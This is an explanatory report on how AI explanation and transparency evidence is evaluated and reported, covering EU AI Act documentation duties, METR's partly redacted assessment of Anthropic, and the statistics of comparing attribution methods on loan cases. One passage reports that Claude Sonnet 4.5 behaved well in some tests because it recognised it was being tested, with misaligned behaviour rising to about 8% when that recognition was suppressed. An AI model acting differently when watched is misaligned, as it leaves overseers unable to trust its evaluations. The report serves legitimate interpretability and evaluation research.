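Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

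The AI Office's full enforcement role was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* (2026). The Office can therefore ask for documents that the public never sees. However, a provider that has never tested the faithfulness of its model's written reasoning would have no results to hand over, and Article 53 does not specifically require it to produce any.

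#### The three standards

ISO/IEC 12792 could make disclosures easier to compare by giving them common categories, though developers could still measure the same items differently. ISO/IEC TS 6254 deals more directly with explanations. It describes the objectives that different people may have for explanations and approaches to meeting those objectives. This can help an organisation choose a method, but it can't establish that the method works on the organisation's model.

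IEEE 7001 comes closest to a measurable requirement. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. At one level, a user can ask a robot why it has just done something, and at the next, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The standard's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, but the levels mostly concern what information a system provides. An assessor could go further by creating the hypothetical situation and checking whether the robot behaves as predicted.

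### Findings whose evidence stays private

An outside evaluator with deeper access might settle whether a developer's claims are true when rules and published documents don't. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators that let it redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

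METR's first major report under its arrangement with Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Some evidence remained public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimate, which comes from an index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A reader with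 only the benchmark data could reasonably conclude that the speed-up was much smaller or larger.

#### What a reader can conclude

When the evidence is private, a reader has to treat the finding as testimony. Its weight depends on how much more likely the evaluator is to report it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose an evaluator would report a doubling of progress in 90% of cases where it had occurred and in 15% of cases where it had not. The report would multiply the odds of a doubling by six. If ambiguous evidence or pressure from the company raised the second figure to 45%, the report would only double the odds. Nobody knows the real figures, but an evaluator's independence and record give some indication.

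METR's record is encouraging. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but did receive free use of Anthropic's models. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR could state that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore distinguish a report with minor redactions from one that rests largely on private evidence.

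METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Even if everyone involved was honest, another competent evaluator might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence. Readers can reasonably conclude that well-informed outsiders think progress has roughly doubled, but they can't check how those outsiders got from the private evidence to that figure.

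Redaction can also change the impression a document gives without making any sentence false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said the central estimate was just below two and that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold of two.

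In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

#### The case for redaction

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave the broader reason that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The argument has some force here because details of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, and METR was assessing the risk of faster progress.

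The same reason could cover information that is merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell when it does. METR reduces this problem by describing every redaction that was important to its conclusions, including in a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A second evaluator with access to the same material could reduce it further. If the two worked separately and reached similar estimates, readers would have less reason to worry that the result depended on one team's judgement, and Anthropic would not have to publish the details.

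## Designing one study that compares several methods

A comparison of explanation methods involves many small choices, and researchers who make them after seeing the scores can end up choosing the winner as well. They can avoid this by working through the choices in order and giving a reason for each:

1. State the claim under test and how someone will use the result.
2. Fix the model output and the units into which the input is divided.
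3. Choose a faithfulness specification and justify it by the intended use.
4. Add comparators: a random explanation, no explanation and a cheap method.
5. Use more than one metric, or more than one judge if the evidence is text.
6. Test on both planted and natural behaviours.
7. Run every method on the same cases and analyse the differences case by case.
8. Set the decision rule before running the study.

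### From a claim to a score

Suppose a lender wants to choose between two attribution methods, A and B, for writing refusal notices that give two reasons. The study could test whether correcting the two factors A ranks highest lowers the predicted probability of default by more than correcting the two B ranks highest. "Correcting" a factor means giving it the value of a reference applicant. This claim is testable, unlike the vaguer "A explains the model better", because it fixes the output, the number of reasons and the metric, here a version of comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues give grounds for choosing a reference applicant whom the lender would barely approve.

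Fixing the units can take some work. The models in *DocXEval* read a document's words, their positions and an image of the page. The study therefore groups features into whole words and image patches, adds up the attributions in each group, and scales down the larger groups so that size alone doesn't make them look important. For example, a word made of three tokens that score 0.2 each has a total of 0.6 but a final score of 0.2. The scaling helps when comparing words with patches, but a reader who wants the word's whole contribution needs the total of 0.6.

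*DocXEval* also tests possible fill-ins before scoring any explanations. It replaces a random 10 to 80% of the groups and measures how well the model still performs. Because this pilot uses no attributions, researchers can't use it to pick the fill-in that makes a favoured method look best.

### Comparators

Scoring a random explanation shows how much of a method's score could be obtained without any information about the model. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark for tabular data, includes a random explanation alongside six attribution methods. The table shows some of its results for a logistic regression model on HELOC, a credit dataset. The two prediction gaps measure how much the model's output changes when noise is added to the top-ranked features and to the other features, respectively.

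| Explanation | Gap on important features (higher is better) | Gap on unimportant features (lower is better) | Rank agreement with the reference explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.046 |
| Gradients | 0.076 | 0.073 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.682 |
| Gradient × input | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.029 |

On important features, SHAP's score is only about a sixth of the way from the random score to the gradients score. Without the random row, SHAP would seem to do more than half as well as gradients (0.045 against 0.076).

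SHAP's rank agreement is even lower than the random explanation's, which suggests a mismatch between definitions of importance more than a failure of SHAP. Gradients scored perfectly, which indicates that the reference explanation ranks features by the model's coefficients, whereas SHAP measures each feature's contribution to the prediction. Coefficients and contributions can rank features differently even in a linear model, as they did for f = 3a + 2b. A score below chance is therefore a good reason to recheck whether the metric suits the method.

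If a person or an AI investigator will use the explanation, the study also needs a group that works without one, as in AuditBench. The simple method depends on the task. For the lender, it could be correcting one factor at a time and ranking the factors by the effect of each correction.

### Choosing metrics, judges and targets

Researchers can test their metrics by damaging an explanation and checking whether its score gets worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* did this with six metrics. Infidelity failed this test when the researchers permuted the explanation, and two measures of simplicity gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. These simplicity measures depend only on how concentrated the attributions are, so an explanation that gives all the credit to one irrelevant feature scores well.

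*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) recommends piloting the metrics on a few images and keeping those that rank methods consistently from image to image but correlate weakly with each other, so that the study doesn't measure the same thing twice. Weak correlation can also mean that one of the metrics is invalid, so it makes sense to run the damage test first.

Using several metrics is less informative if they measure similar things. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compared methods that identify which parts of a supplied text a language model relied on. Two of its metrics ranked the methods similarly, but a third ranked them differently. A study that used only the two similar metrics would have given the false impression that metrics agree on the ranking.

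When judges label text, they should all see the same cases. *C2-Faith* (2026) compares pairs of judges with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one judge is right and the other is wrong. If both are right on 150 of 200 cases, those 150 give no evidence about which judge is better.

Planted behaviours have known answers, but methods may do better on them than in ordinary use. Geng and colleagues found that the KL score misranked discovered circuits more often in pretrained models than in semi-synthetic ones, whichever replacement signals they used. The tasks and candidate circuits also differed, so they don't attribute this to how the models were built. The lender could train a copy of its model with a planted penalty for one postcode, check whether each method finds the penalty, and report the result separately from the scores on the real model. Experiments like those in CHIVE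 can establish some of the causes of natural behaviours.

### A worked comparison on 200 loan cases

The numbers in this example are invented. The lender runs both methods on the same 200 refused applications and measures comprehensiveness. It also measures sufficiency loss, which is the fall in predicted risk when only the two listed factors keep the applicant's values.

| Ranking of factors | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) |
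|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Each factor corrected alone | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Method A | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Method B | 0.31 | 0.17 |

For each application, the lender subtracts B's comprehensiveness from A's. The differences have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so the 95% confidence interval is

0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.20 / √200, or about 0.012 to 0.068.

Pairing matters because any sensible ranking scores high on some applications. If the lender had tested the methods on separate sets of 200 applications, and each method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval around the same average difference would have been about −0.009 to 0.089, which is inconclusive.

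The interval treats the 200 applications as independent. If the lender reran each method five times, it should average the five scores for each application before calculating the interval. Treating the 1,000 scores as separate cases would make the result look more precise than it is.

The lender now uses B, and its rule was to switch to A if the whole interval for comprehensiveness was above zero, which it is. A would have failed a stricter rule that the whole interval be above 0.02, which the lender might have set if a smaller gain would not justify new software. Someone who chose between these rules after seeing the interval could justify either switching to A or keeping B.

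A's lead over correcting each factor alone is only 0.01. If those differences also have a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval is −0.018 to 0.038, so the study gives the lender no good reason to pay more for A. It doesn't show that the two methods are equally good either. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) sensibly requires both a non-significant test and an interval tightly around zero for a claim of equality. Whether 0.038 is close enough to zero depends on how large a gain would matter to the lender.

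Four rankings make six pairs, and the more pairs the lender tests, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which *C2-Faith* also uses, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here from 0.05 to about 0.008. The comparison of A with B has a p-value of about 0.005, so it is still significant.

#### When the second metric reverses the order

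On sufficiency, B is better by 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval for B's advantage is 0.015 to 0.085, so this result is also unlikely to be due to chance.

The lender can conclude that A is better at finding factors whose correction would lower the predicted risk, and that B is better at finding factors that account for a high risk on their own. It can't conclude that either method is more faithful in general. The lender had chosen comprehensiveness as the deciding measure because of the notice's purpose, so A is still the better method for this use, but the report should include the reversal in ranking. If the lender had not justified a specification in advance, the study would not support choosing either method.

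### Ranges and the stability of a ranking

Both metrics in the example measure changes in probability, so the lender can report A's advantage over B as a range from −0.05 to 0.04, with the interval for each metric. The range should cover every metric in the plan, including any on which the preferred method did badly.

A study whose metrics have different units needs to compare methods by rank rather than by raw score. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods for images and three-dimensional data. It ranks the methods on each metric separately, then reports the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks.

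Occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records the change in output, shows why the spread in a method's ranks matters. On images, it came second on faithfulness correlation and sixteenth on pixel flipping. Its ranks over the 11 faithfulness metrics had a mean of about 9 and a standard deviation of about 5. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17 would have nearly the same spread, so the mean is a poor guide to how occlusion would do on any particular metric. In *DocXEval*, occlusion was the most faithful method overall. The two studies used different data, models and features, so their results do not contradict each other, but a lender could not safely rely on either.

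Ranks can also hide ties. For LATEC's three-dimensional medical images, three faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods in the same order, which mostly matches the order in which the paper lists them, so the underlying scores may have been tied. A mean rank would count this apparent agreement three times.

#### Measuring stability

Researchers can use a bootstrap to check whether a ranking depends on the particular cases. They draw 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ranking. They repeat this thousands of times. In the loan example, A would beat B on comprehensiveness in about 99.8% of the draws but beat the low-compute method in only about 76%.

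These figures apply to averages over 200 applications. If the differences follow a normal distribution, A beats B on only about 58% of individual applications. An applicant who receives one notice therefore has much less reason than the lender to prefer A.

A bootstrap also can't show what would happen on different data. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) gives a bootstrap interval for each rank in a comparison of image captioning metrics. One metric's intervals were fairly narrow, but it ranked first on one dataset (interval 1 to 2) and seventeenth on another (interval 13 to 20).

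Kendall's W measures agreement across several rankings. With m rankings of n methods,

W = 12S / [ m²(n³ − n) ],

where S is the sum of squared differences between each method's total rank and the average total. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that every method has the same total. Suppose three datasets rank methods A, B and C as 1, 2, 3, then 1, 3, 2, then 2, 1, 3. The totals are 4, 6 and 8, so S is 8 and W is 0.44. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) found a W of only 0.07 for metrics that check whether cited sources support an answer. The best metric on one dataset was therefore a poor guide to the best on the next.

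### Why one average hides the choice

The lender might want to combine comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one score, but the result depends on how it does so:

| Way of combining the two differences | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | B leads by 0.005 |
| 60% comprehensiveness, 40% sufficiency | A leads by 0.004 |
| Each difference divided by its standard deviation, then equal weights | Tie |

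The measurements are the same in every row. A reader who saw only the combined score would not know that the lender had decided how much each question mattered.

Counting wins can also hide consistent differences between methods. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) treats each combination of dataset, model and evaluation protocol as one test case and estimates how often one method beats another. This makes a result less dependent on one unusual set-up. But a method that won every comprehensiveness test and lost every sufficiency test could have a 50% win rate, the same as if the two methods differed only by chance.

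Another option is to discard only the methods that are clearly worse. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The options that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. Stefanowski and colleagues use this front to narrow down a set of counterfactual explanations, and the same approach works for methods. In the loan example, random order drops out, while A, B and the cheap method remain. To choose among the remaining options, Stefanowski and colleagues can select the one closest to an ideal point, which has the best value on every criterion. This doesn't require asking users for their preferences, but the scale of each criterion affects the distances, so it still involves choosing weights.

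### The dispute over a common yardstick

Researchers disagree about whether the field needs shared tests, better definitions, evaluations for each context, or proof that explanations are useful in practice.

#### Shared benchmarks and software

Without shared tools, researchers can choose their own data, code and settings for every paper. *OpenXAI* supplies datasets, trained models, metrics and public leaderboards, so researchers can test a new method under the same conditions as older ones. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) presents software with more than 30 metrics, along with tools for checking how one setting affects a ranking. LATEC's large set of metrics makes it harder to select one that favors a particular method.

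These tools make results easier to reproduce, but researchers still have to decide what to measure. Hedström and colleagues themselves say that no metric suits every task. Klein and colleagues note that LATEC compares methods with each other but doesn't establish how faithful any of them is, so even its top-ranked method could be inadequate for a lender.

#### Formal problems first

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) argues that researchers should define what makes an explanation correct before designing methods or benchmarks. It proposes that they start with what users need to know, state this as a formal problem, and only then develop a method and test it, both theoretically and on data with known answers.

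Their main example is a feature that helps a model without being related to what it predicts. Suppose a model has to predict y from x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is unrelated to y and x₁ equals y − x₂. The best model adds the two, because x₂ cancels the unwanted part of x₁. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Age could be one if a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, because normal blood pressure changes with age.

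Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can all assign importance to suppressors, which are features that improve a model's predictions but have no statistical association with the target. Haufe and colleagues consider this a fault, because a doctor may conclude that a suppressor such as age is linked to the disease. Faithfulness metrics don't detect the problem, since deleting a suppressor makes the predictions worse. *EXACT* (2024) makes the same objection to the metrics in *OpenXAI* and *Quantus*, and offers benchmark data with known feature properties instead.

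Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. Take y = 1 and x₂ = 2, so x₁ = −1 and the model's output is 1. If x₂ really rises to 3, x₁ falls to −2 and the output stays at 1. If someone changes only the recorded value of x₂ to 3, the output rises to 2. An explanation that credits x₂ therefore correctly describes how the model uses its inputs, but it is misleading about what happens when x₂ really changes.

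An American refusal notice concerns the factors the lender scored, so a suppressor could belong on it. Haufe and colleagues' criterion would leave the suppressor out. That criterion is better suited to an applicant who asks how to become less likely to default.

Agarwal and colleagues generate artificial data with independent features for their benchmark. If the features were correlated, an accurate model might rely on different features from the ones that determined the labels, and a correct explanation of the model would then score badly. But data with independent features can't contain suppressors, so the benchmark can't detect the failure that most concerns Haufe and colleagues.

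#### Evaluation by context

Shanklin and colleagues start from the setting in which people will use an explanation. For refusal notices, the law and the purpose of the notice narrow the choice of comparisons in a way that no general benchmark could. However, results from different settings may not be comparable. A hospital could learn little from the lender's study about which method to use, though it could reuse the design and code.

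#### Success on a practical task

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed judging methods by whether they help with practical problems. The interpretability team behind it had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It could measure improvements in reconstruction, but didn't know what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from practical tests. It had hoped that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders did help researchers discover unexpected things.

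In the post's leading example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers changed the model's activations to suppress this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They used a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which worked better than sparse autoencoders. The team therefore recommends trying simple methods first, which is also the reason for including a simple comparator.

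Practical success is an imperfect measure of a method. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only explicit admissions and then miss strategic deception. An intervention can also work without anyone understanding why. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, without an application in mind. The DeepMind team allows for exploratory work but wants researchers to check the resulting insights with an objective test. Such a test can measure understanding, for example by having researchers predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

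#### Where the positions fit together

Much of the dispute is about the order of steps. A lender could use the legal context to decide what its notices must do, define that requirement formally, run the evaluation with *Quantus*, and then check whether applicants can use the notices to find errors in their records. Haufe and colleagues accept that *Quantus* can help assess secondary qualities such as robustness, once researchers have validated a method for its purpose.

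The remaining disagreement is about how much a good result counts when nobody has stated the problem. In that case, a high rank on a general leaderboard is weak evidence, because the SHAP result in *OpenXAI* shows that a method can score near or below chance when the benchmark was designed for a different question. Practical success can be enough for a developer who only wants to stop a behaviour, but not for a lender that must give accurate reasons, even if applicants find inaccurate ones helpful.

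## What a common report should contain

Readers can check a comparison like the lender's only if the paper reports the reference applicant, the metric, the number of cases and every other choice that could change the result. Researchers have proposed several templates for reporting such choices. Each covers part of what a reader needs, and together they include most of the fields needed in a minimum record for any transparency evidence.

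### A card for the metric

In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed the XAI Evaluation Card, a form to accompany any study that introduces a new metric for explanations. It has twelve fields in four groups:

- **Identity:** the metric's name, the properties it measures, and its grounding level (functional, human or application)
- **Scope:** the evaluation context and the metric's assumptions
- **Validation:** available code, validation evidence, gaming risk and known failure cases
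- **Relationships:** related metrics, the handling of disagreements with them, and limitations

Their completed example is the deletion test, which they class as a functionally-grounded metric of faithfulness. They link to code and record the test's known weaknesses in separate fields: sensitivity to what replaces the deleted features under "validation evidence", unnatural inputs under "gaming risk", and correlated features under "failure cases".

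The entry on disagreement is the most useful. If the deletion and insertion tests conflict, Gipiškis and Kurasova prioritize deletion when the user needs to know which features the model needs, for example in a safety audit. They choose the metric to suit its purpose, as the lender did when it chose comprehensiveness for its refusal notices.

The card has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better. Such a field could have prevented the example's confusion of high and low scores. The card also describes a metric in general, not how a particular study used it. The example mentions zeros, average values and blurring as possible fill-ins, so two studies could attach identical cards, use different fill-ins and reach opposite rankings.

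### A checklist for the attribution

Sarpong and Commey designed their ten-item checklist for any study that reports attributions, so it records each study's settings. They illustrate it with a credit model and TreeSHAP, a fast method for calculating Shapley values for models built from decision trees.

| Item | Entry for the credit model |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Gradient-boosted trees; probability of default for one applicant |
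| 2. Features | The 14 columns of the credit data |
| 3. Reference input | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| 4. Value function | Interventional |
| 5. Path or sampling design | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| 6. Axioms | Seven, including completeness and symmetry |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Exact calculation, no sampling error |
| 8. Sanity checks | Attributions change when the model's weights are random |
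| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 under random noise |
| 10. Known failures | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71), so the method gives their joint effect too little credit |

The list makes gaps easy to spot. Item 9 requires at least one stability metric as well as a faithfulness metric, but the example reports only infidelity, which measures faithfulness. Item 7's claim of no sampling error holds only for the 1,000 reference records in item 3. Unless those records are the whole training set, a different 1,000 could give different attributions, as happened in the SHAP reruns.

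The infidelity score is also hard to interpret. It is an average squared error, so 0.012 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points in the predicted probability of default. Whether that is good depends on how much the noise changed the predictions and how a random attribution would have scored. The checklist has no item for comparators or for the decision that the attribution will inform.

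### What public reports of AI tests leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of AI models in general. Unlike the similarly named XAI Evaluation Card, the system it describes collects benchmark descriptions, records of test runs and model details from existing sources and combines them in a public database. Readers can then trace a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the exact version of the benchmark, the part of it that the model attempted and the scoring rule.

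The database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, and most lacked basic details:

- Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For most tests there are only two such settings, the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, and the maximum length of that output.
- For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings and the outsiders' entries 16.6%.
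- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation fields, which is 3 out of 28.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

Some of these gaps may be in the database rather than in the original reports. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source that Reuel and colleagues used, so the median benchmark had none, even if its own paper documented it well. The figures still show what a reader can learn from public collections of results.

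### Templates for medicine

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items for evaluating explanations in systems that support clinical decisions. The first is the purpose of the explanations. Clinicians then rate relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales. For example, a long hospital stay may predict that a patient will get worse, but a doctor can't act on it, so Brankovic and colleagues would usually leave it off the screen.

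CLIX-M has no item for faithfulness to the model. Its "correctness" item means agreement with a known right answer, so an explanation that correctly exposed a model's reliance on an irrelevant mark in a scan would score badly. "Robustness" concerns whether researchers combined several explanation methods, and "consistency" covers sensitivity to design choices and agreement between explanations. Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan to seek wider agreement through a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that it still needs prospective validation in clinical settings.

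The explainability card in *Evaluating Explainability*, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, includes fidelity. The paper recommends testing explanations for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order, and showing medical experts only those that pass the first three tests. This procedure could discard the most valuable explanations. In the paper's example, a heat map shows that a classifier relies on patient information in the background of a scan. The heat map would fail the plausibility test, so the experts would never see this evidence that the classifier was flawed.

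None of the five templates has a full set of fields for circuits, written reasoning or audit tests.

| Template | Circuits | Written reasoning | Audit tests | Another omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI Evaluation Card | No field for replacement signals | No field for the judge's prompt | No field for the investigator or budget | Direction of the score |
| Ten-item checklist | Outside its scope | No item; attribution for language models is left as an open problem | No item | Comparators and intended use |
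| Evaluation Cards | No field | Settings of an AI judge, but no definition of an acknowledged hint | Limits on AI agents, but not uplift | Faithfulness of explanations |
| CLIX-M | No item | No item for whether the text matches the computation | No item for finding planted faults | Faithfulness to the model |
| Explainability card | No field | No field | Usefulness to clinicians, but not success in finding unknown faults | Thresholds for a good score |

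### A minimum record

The record below combines the templates and fills their main gaps. Its fields for output, settings and uncertainty come mostly from Sarpong and Commey. The field for known failures appears in several templates, and the field for intended use comes from the two medical templates. The fields for comparators and redactions are new.

| Field | What to report | Error it would expose |
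|---|---|---|
| Claim and use | What the evidence should show, and who will act on it | Recommending a method for a question it does not suit |
| System and version | The exact model, with any filters and tools around it | Treating results from an early snapshot as results for the released model |
| Output and units | The score or behaviour explained, and the features, components or text used | Comparing pixels with patches, or a raw score with a probability |
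| Method settings | Reference input, value function, sample size and similar choices | Mistaking answers to two different questions for a contradiction |
| Faithfulness specification or judge prompt | Comparisons, pass criterion, averaging rule and direction of the score; for text, the judge and its full prompt | Reading a change of judge as a change in the model |
| Comparators | A random explanation, no explanation and a simple method | Praising a score that is close to chance |
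| Uncertainty | Number of independent cases, intervals and variation between reruns | Relying on a ranking that new cases could reverse |
| Robustness by type | Separate results for input changes, reruns and retraining, metric settings, and manipulation | Taking stability under noise as protection against a dishonest provider |
| Access and redactions | What the investigators could see, what they withheld and who decided | Mistaking testimony for evidence that readers can check |
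| Known failures | Conditions in which the method or metric goes wrong | Using a method where its designers already know it fails |
| Code and data | Links, software versions and changes to default settings | Blaming a method for a difference between toolkits |

Several fields in the report need different entries for circuits, written reasoning and audit tests, the three kinds of evidence that existing templates neglect. For a circuit, the settings include how researchers extracted it and what signals replaced those from the rest of the network. For written reasoning, they include the hint given to the model and whether the judge read the full reasoning or only the final answer. For an audit test, researchers should report the investigator, tools, budget and success rule, how they planted the behaviour, and how often the investigator reported faults in models that had none.

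Clinical studies show why comparators and uncertainty need their own fields. Of the 42 studies that Babakov and colleagues reviewed, 16 assessed an explanation method without comparing it to anything, and 29 did not test their results statistically. None registered its plan in advance. Half of the studies reported a positive effect, but without a comparison group or a statistical test, readers can't tell how many of those effects were real.

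Authors should fill in every field, even if only with "not tested", so that readers at least know whether the test was done. *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* points out that a gap in a report leaves readers unsure whether the authors forgot a detail, made a mistake in the research or had something to hide.

### The record for one published study

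*Evaluating Explainability* includes a case study that compares two ways of drawing heat maps for a network that detects breast lesions. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and measures the effect on its output. Eigen CAM shows the main patterns in the network's activations. The entries below come from the paper's main text.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | Ablation CAM is more plausible and more faithful than Eigen CAM; the intended users are clinicians |
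| System and version | A Faster R-CNN detector, trained on images of fatty breast tissue with lesions of 7 mm radius |
| Output and units | Heat maps of image regions; the score they explain is not stated |
| Method settings | Not stated, including the network layer that supplies the heat map |
| Faithfulness specification | Mask the top region or randomise the network's layers, then measure changes in the heat map and in accuracy |
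| Comparators | Only the two methods; no random heat map |
| Uncertainty | 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion; no intervals |
| Robustness by type | Input changes: X-ray dose and rotation. Metric: three similarity measures. No tests of reruns, retraining or manipulation |
| Access and redactions | Direct access to the network; no redactions mentioned |
| Known failures | Eigen CAM may not pick out small lesions |
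| Code and data | Images from the M-SYNTH dataset; no link to the case study's code |

The entry for the faithfulness specification makes it easier to see than the prose does that the paper's pass criterion differs from that of comprehensiveness. The paper illustrates high fidelity with a case in which masking the top region changed the heat map a lot but left the network's prediction the same. It counts this case as a success because the heat map responded to the change. By the standard of comprehensiveness, the heat map did badly, because the region it ranked highest did not matter to the prediction. A method could therefore do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

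The synthetic images come with the true position of each lesion, so researchers can use them to test whether a heat map is plausible. They can't confirm that the heat map is faithful, because they don't show which pixels the network used.

A reader could not repeat this comparison from the record or judge how much better than chance either method was. The case study was meant to demonstrate a framework, so these gaps matter less than they would in a paper recommending Ablation CAM to hospitals.

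### Would authors only tick boxes?

Medicine has used reporting guidelines for decades. The best known is CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first published in 1996. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. On 25 of 27 measures, reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. Trial reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain adequately how researchers concealed the next treatment assignment from the people enrolling patients (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%).

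This is encouraging but weak evidence. None of the evaluations assigned journals or papers at random, and journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors. Three of the review's five authors were on the executive of the group behind CONSORT. Turner and colleagues concluded that reporting remained inadequate even in endorsing journals.

Randomised trials have since tested ways of promoting guidelines, with mostly disappointing results. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE*. The journal asked half of the authors to complete a checklist from the ARRIVE guidelines and say where in the manuscript they had covered each item. No accepted manuscript in either group complied fully. Compliance improved on only one of the 38 items, the description of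 how the animals were kept, where it rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and other evidence suggests this matters. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined 12 published trials. Six had used the wrong version of the checklist. Of the other six, only one had a checklist that fully matched the paper on six core items. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a completed checklist can give editors false reassurance.

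Reminders and templates have not clearly solved the problem either. In the trial described in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, adequate reporting was 2.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0) when reviewers were reminded of ten CONSORT items. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested a template with the guideline's items built in. Authors who received it reported 57% of items completely, compared with 50% for those who only received a recommendation to use the guideline. Only 37 of 130 participants returned a manuscript, so the trial could neither confirm nor rule out a useful effect.

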